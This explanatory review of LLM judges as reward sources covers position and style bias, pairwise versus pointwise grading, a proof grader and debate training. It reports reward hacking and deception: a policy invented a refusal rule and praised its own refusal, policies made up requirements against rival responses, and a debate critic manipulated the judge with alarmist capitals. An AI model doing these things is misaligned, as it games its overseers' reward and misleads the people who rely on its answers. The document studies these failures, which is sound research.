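In training, a learner can remove the shared error without comparisons by subtracting the slate's mean reward, as GRPO does. Comparisons also introduce an error that single scores can't have, since a judge may favour a response because of its position. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models as judges, reports that they favoured the first response on every criterion and in every language. When judging overall quality, they picked whichever response came first in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 5.4%. But *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that three other judges favoured the second response. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose it more than 60% of the time, while people chose it half the time.

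Developers can counter position bias by showing the judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of judgements. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) proves that choosing the order at random is enough for training. The bias is then unrelated to a response's content, so it adds noise without changing the average update. In Yu's experiments, reversing the outcomes of a random quarter of comparisons made training collapse, but the same rate of errors barely affected it when they were caused by position or concentrated among near-ties.

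A judge's bias towards a style is harder to remove, because the style is part of the response and the policy can learn to produce more of it. *PRIMEAPE* also reports that when people called a pair of responses a tie but the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time.

### Language models grading singly and in pairs

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested how style affects both ways of grading. Their judges were four open language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each judge scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7. It also compared responses in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders, and chose the better one or called a tie.

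In one experiment, each judge chose between two answers to a question from MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. Tripathi and colleagues counted how often the rewritten answer now won. In another experiment, a program confirmed that both responses followed every formatting instruction in the prompt, so the right verdict was a tie.

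| Judge | Reversals when scoring | Reversals when comparing | Ties when scoring | Ties when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

Averaged over the four judges, style reversed about 35% of pairwise comparisons and 9% of the orders given by absolute scores. Larger judges weren't consistently more resistant to style than smaller ones.

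The coarse scale probably accounts for part of this difference. Two responses that follow every instruction can both get a 7, but responses can also get equal scores even when they really differ in quality, as happened with the annotators of HelpSteer2. MT-Bench doesn't supply correct verdicts to check against either, so a reversal there shows that rewriting the answer changed the result, but not that the new result was wrong.

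In a third experiment, which did have correct verdicts, Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed all three formatting instructions with an assertive one that broke one, two or three of them. The assertive tone made comparisons much less accurate, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two instructions, but hardly affected the accuracy of scores. This is the best evidence in the paper for absolute scores, although it covers only instruction-following and judges that don't write out their reasoning first.

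The judges' comparisons also sometimes contradicted one another. When Llama 3 70B preferred A to B and B to C, it failed to prefer A to C in 7.6% of cases. The rate for a smaller Llama 3 model was 10.8%.

In other experiments, comparisons were more reliable. Yu had language models judge attempts at simulated control tasks and found them 7–10 percentage points more accurate when comparing two attempts than when scoring each one. The gap was larger for the stronger judge. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) tested whether judges could tell sound reasoning from reasoning by a model that had seen a hint. Small judges did little better than guessing when they graded one piece of reasoning at a time, but were more reliable with pairs. These results are compatible with those of Tripathi and colleagues, who deliberately gave the worse response an attractive style, because comparing responses can help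 a judge see real differences and also make it more susceptible to irrelevant ones.

Yu's results also complicate Christiano's expectation that comparisons help most early in training, when nearly every output is bad. Yu trained policies on a language model's comparisons to meet a requirement that the usual reward left out. The policies met this requirement in all five runs but landed successfully far less often than policies trained on accurate comparisons. Early in training, most pairs contained two failures of nearly equal quality, and the language model chose between them almost at random.

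A developer can use pairs to train a judge that will later grade responses one at a time. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes building pairs from the single items in a judge's training data and training the judge on both the pairs and the single items. This raised the judge's score on a standard measure of accuracy in grading single items by 2.5 points, to 90.4.

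### When a policy learns to fool the judge

Tests on a fixed set of responses don't show what happens when a policy trains against a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the truth. They trained smaller models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, then used these models as judges to train policies with GRPO.

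Some of the judges scored responses without reasoning first. Policies trained with them eventually earned close to the maximum from their judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Other judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and reasoned before scoring. Policies trained with these judges earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well, but one policy that Liu and colleagues inspected did so by deception. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, it refused and invented a rule against writing such essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker and then a note praising the refusal.

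A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test poorly predicted its value in training. A judge that scored immediately, using written criteria, reached an agreement of 89.7, where 100 is perfect, and one that reasoned first reached 89.3. Yet gpt-oss-120b's ratings of the policies trained on the judge with the criteria fell.

Pairwise comparisons did not prevent these problems either. In a smaller experiment, a judge compared every pair of responses in a slate, and each response's reward was its win rate. A policy trained with an immediate judge again exploited it, and one trained with a reasoning judge again learned to deceive, inventing extra task requirements that its own response met so that the other response looked worse. This second policy, trained from a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts with GPT-4.1 as the judge, almost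 matching o3's 86.8%.

Training on comparisons took about six times as long as training on scores, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* describes a faster method, which picks one response at random and compares each of the others with it. For eight responses, with each pair judged in both orders, this takes 14 comparisons instead of 56, while scoring each response separately takes eight judgements.

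### A learned grader for informal proofs

Some developers keep absolute rewards and put their effort into checking the judge. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical language, which Lean can't check. The grader lists the problems it finds and then gives a score:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or missing details
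- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or gap.

Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs to provide the first training data. If they gave a proof the score s and the grader gave it s′, the grader's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|. Under this rule, a grader could get full reward for correctly giving a bad proof a 0, even if it invented the error it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed errors exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average mark for the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier gave these marks, so they aren't independent evidence of improvement.

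The model that writes the proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (mark for the self-assessment)

where the mark for the self-assessment depends on both the accuracy of its score and the quality of its analysis. A model that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, but one that claims the same proof is perfect earns nothing. For a proof worth 0.5, an honest assessment can earn up to 0.62 in total, while a claim of perfection earns at most 0.5. This scheme needs absolute scores, since a comparison of two worthless proofs wouldn't show that an honest author should call both worthless.

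As the proofs became harder to grade, Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The grader analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the reported errors were real. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If the meta-verifier confirmed none of the reported errors, the proof received a 1. The remaining proofs went to human experts or were dropped from the dataset. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

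Repeated grading catches errors that the grader misses by chance, but not those it can never recognise. If one analysis has a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw, at least one of 64 independent analyses will almost certainly find it. But if the grader can't recognise that kind of flaw, all 64 will accept the proof, the procedure will label it correct, and the next version of the grader will learn the same mistake.

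The best evidence for the system therefore comes from human marking. For competition problems, the system generated and revised many proofs, stopping early if one passed all 64 analyses. Mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring proofs. They judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

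### Debate

Debate helps a judge that might not find an error by itself. One model makes a claim, another attacks it, and the judge reads both sides before deciding. If the debate is about whether one proposal is correct, the verdict is an absolute reward. If two models each defend their own proposal and the judge picks the better one, the verdict is a pairwise preference, and a proposal can win even if both are wrong.

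*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which models debate a single proposal. One model, Alice, proposes a solution to a competition mathematics problem, another, Bob, criticises it, and a language model judges whether the solution is correct. This verdict is Alice's reward in training. Only Alice's first response matters after training, so Bob's criticism is there to make the reward more accurate.

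The judge didn't see the known answers to the problems, but the researchers used them to measure how often Alice was right. When Alice trained on the judge's verdicts without Bob, the judge's approval kept rising, but her accuracy soon peaked and then fell. With debate, her accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy from the judge alone and the peak from training on the known answers. If those peaks were 60% and 80%, debate would reach 69%.

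Bob also learned to manipulate the judge. Besides pointing out specific mistakes, Bob wrote in bold and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. The researchers limited the length of Bob's visible criticism because accuracy had collapsed in early experiments without a limit. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit may also prevent Bob from explaining some real errors.

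A harsh critic can make a judge reject more and more correct proposals even while the proposals become more accurate. This happened in a small training run on mathematics problems with a weak judge and a single random seed. The critic learned to condemn every proposal in strong language. In longer debates, it agreed with the proposal at first and attacked it only in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

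Training can succeed in this situation because it depends on the difference between the rewards for correct and incorrect proposals. Suppose the judge initially accepts 90% of correct proposals and 50% of incorrect ones, and later accepts only 45% and 5%. The difference is still 40 percentage points, so the average update favours correct proposals as strongly as before. But anyone who relied on the individual verdicts would now discard more than half of the correct proposals.

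Both experiments used debates about one proposal. Neither tested whether debates between two proposals would have worked better.

### What a second response can reveal

A judge may not notice that a response omits something important until they see another response that includes it. Suppose a researcher asks a model which experiment to run next. One response gives sensible advice. Another gives the same advice but also warns that some of the test questions appear in the training data, which would invalidate the results. A judge who sees only the first response might miss this problem and give the response 9 out of 10. A judge who sees both can check the data, confirm the problem and prefer the response with the warning.

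This advantage is important if a model might deliberately withhold what it knows, because every sentence of its advice could still be true. A proof checker doesn't have this problem, because it rejects any proof that omits a necessary step.

Comparisons help only if the policy sometimes produces the response with the warning and the judge can recognise the problem once someone points it out. If every sampled response leaves out the warning, comparing them won't reveal the problem. If the problem is too subtle for the judge to understand even with an explanation, the fuller response has no advantage.

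But the final feedback doesn't have to be a preference. A critic in a debate could raise the missing warning while the judge grades a single response. A judge could also read several responses together and still score each one. When Huang and Zhou tried scoring papers in groups of five, the scores had a 0.39 correlation with human scores, slightly below the 0.42 for papers scored alone. But the papers in each group were unrelated, and comparing unrelated papers is unlikely to reveal what each one omits, so this result is weak evidence about scoring several responses to the same prompt together.

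A policy can also exploit a judge that uses one response to assess the other. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained on comparisons invented requirements that the competing response did not meet, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's requirements. A judge therefore has to check that a supposed omission is real and relevant before counting it against a response.
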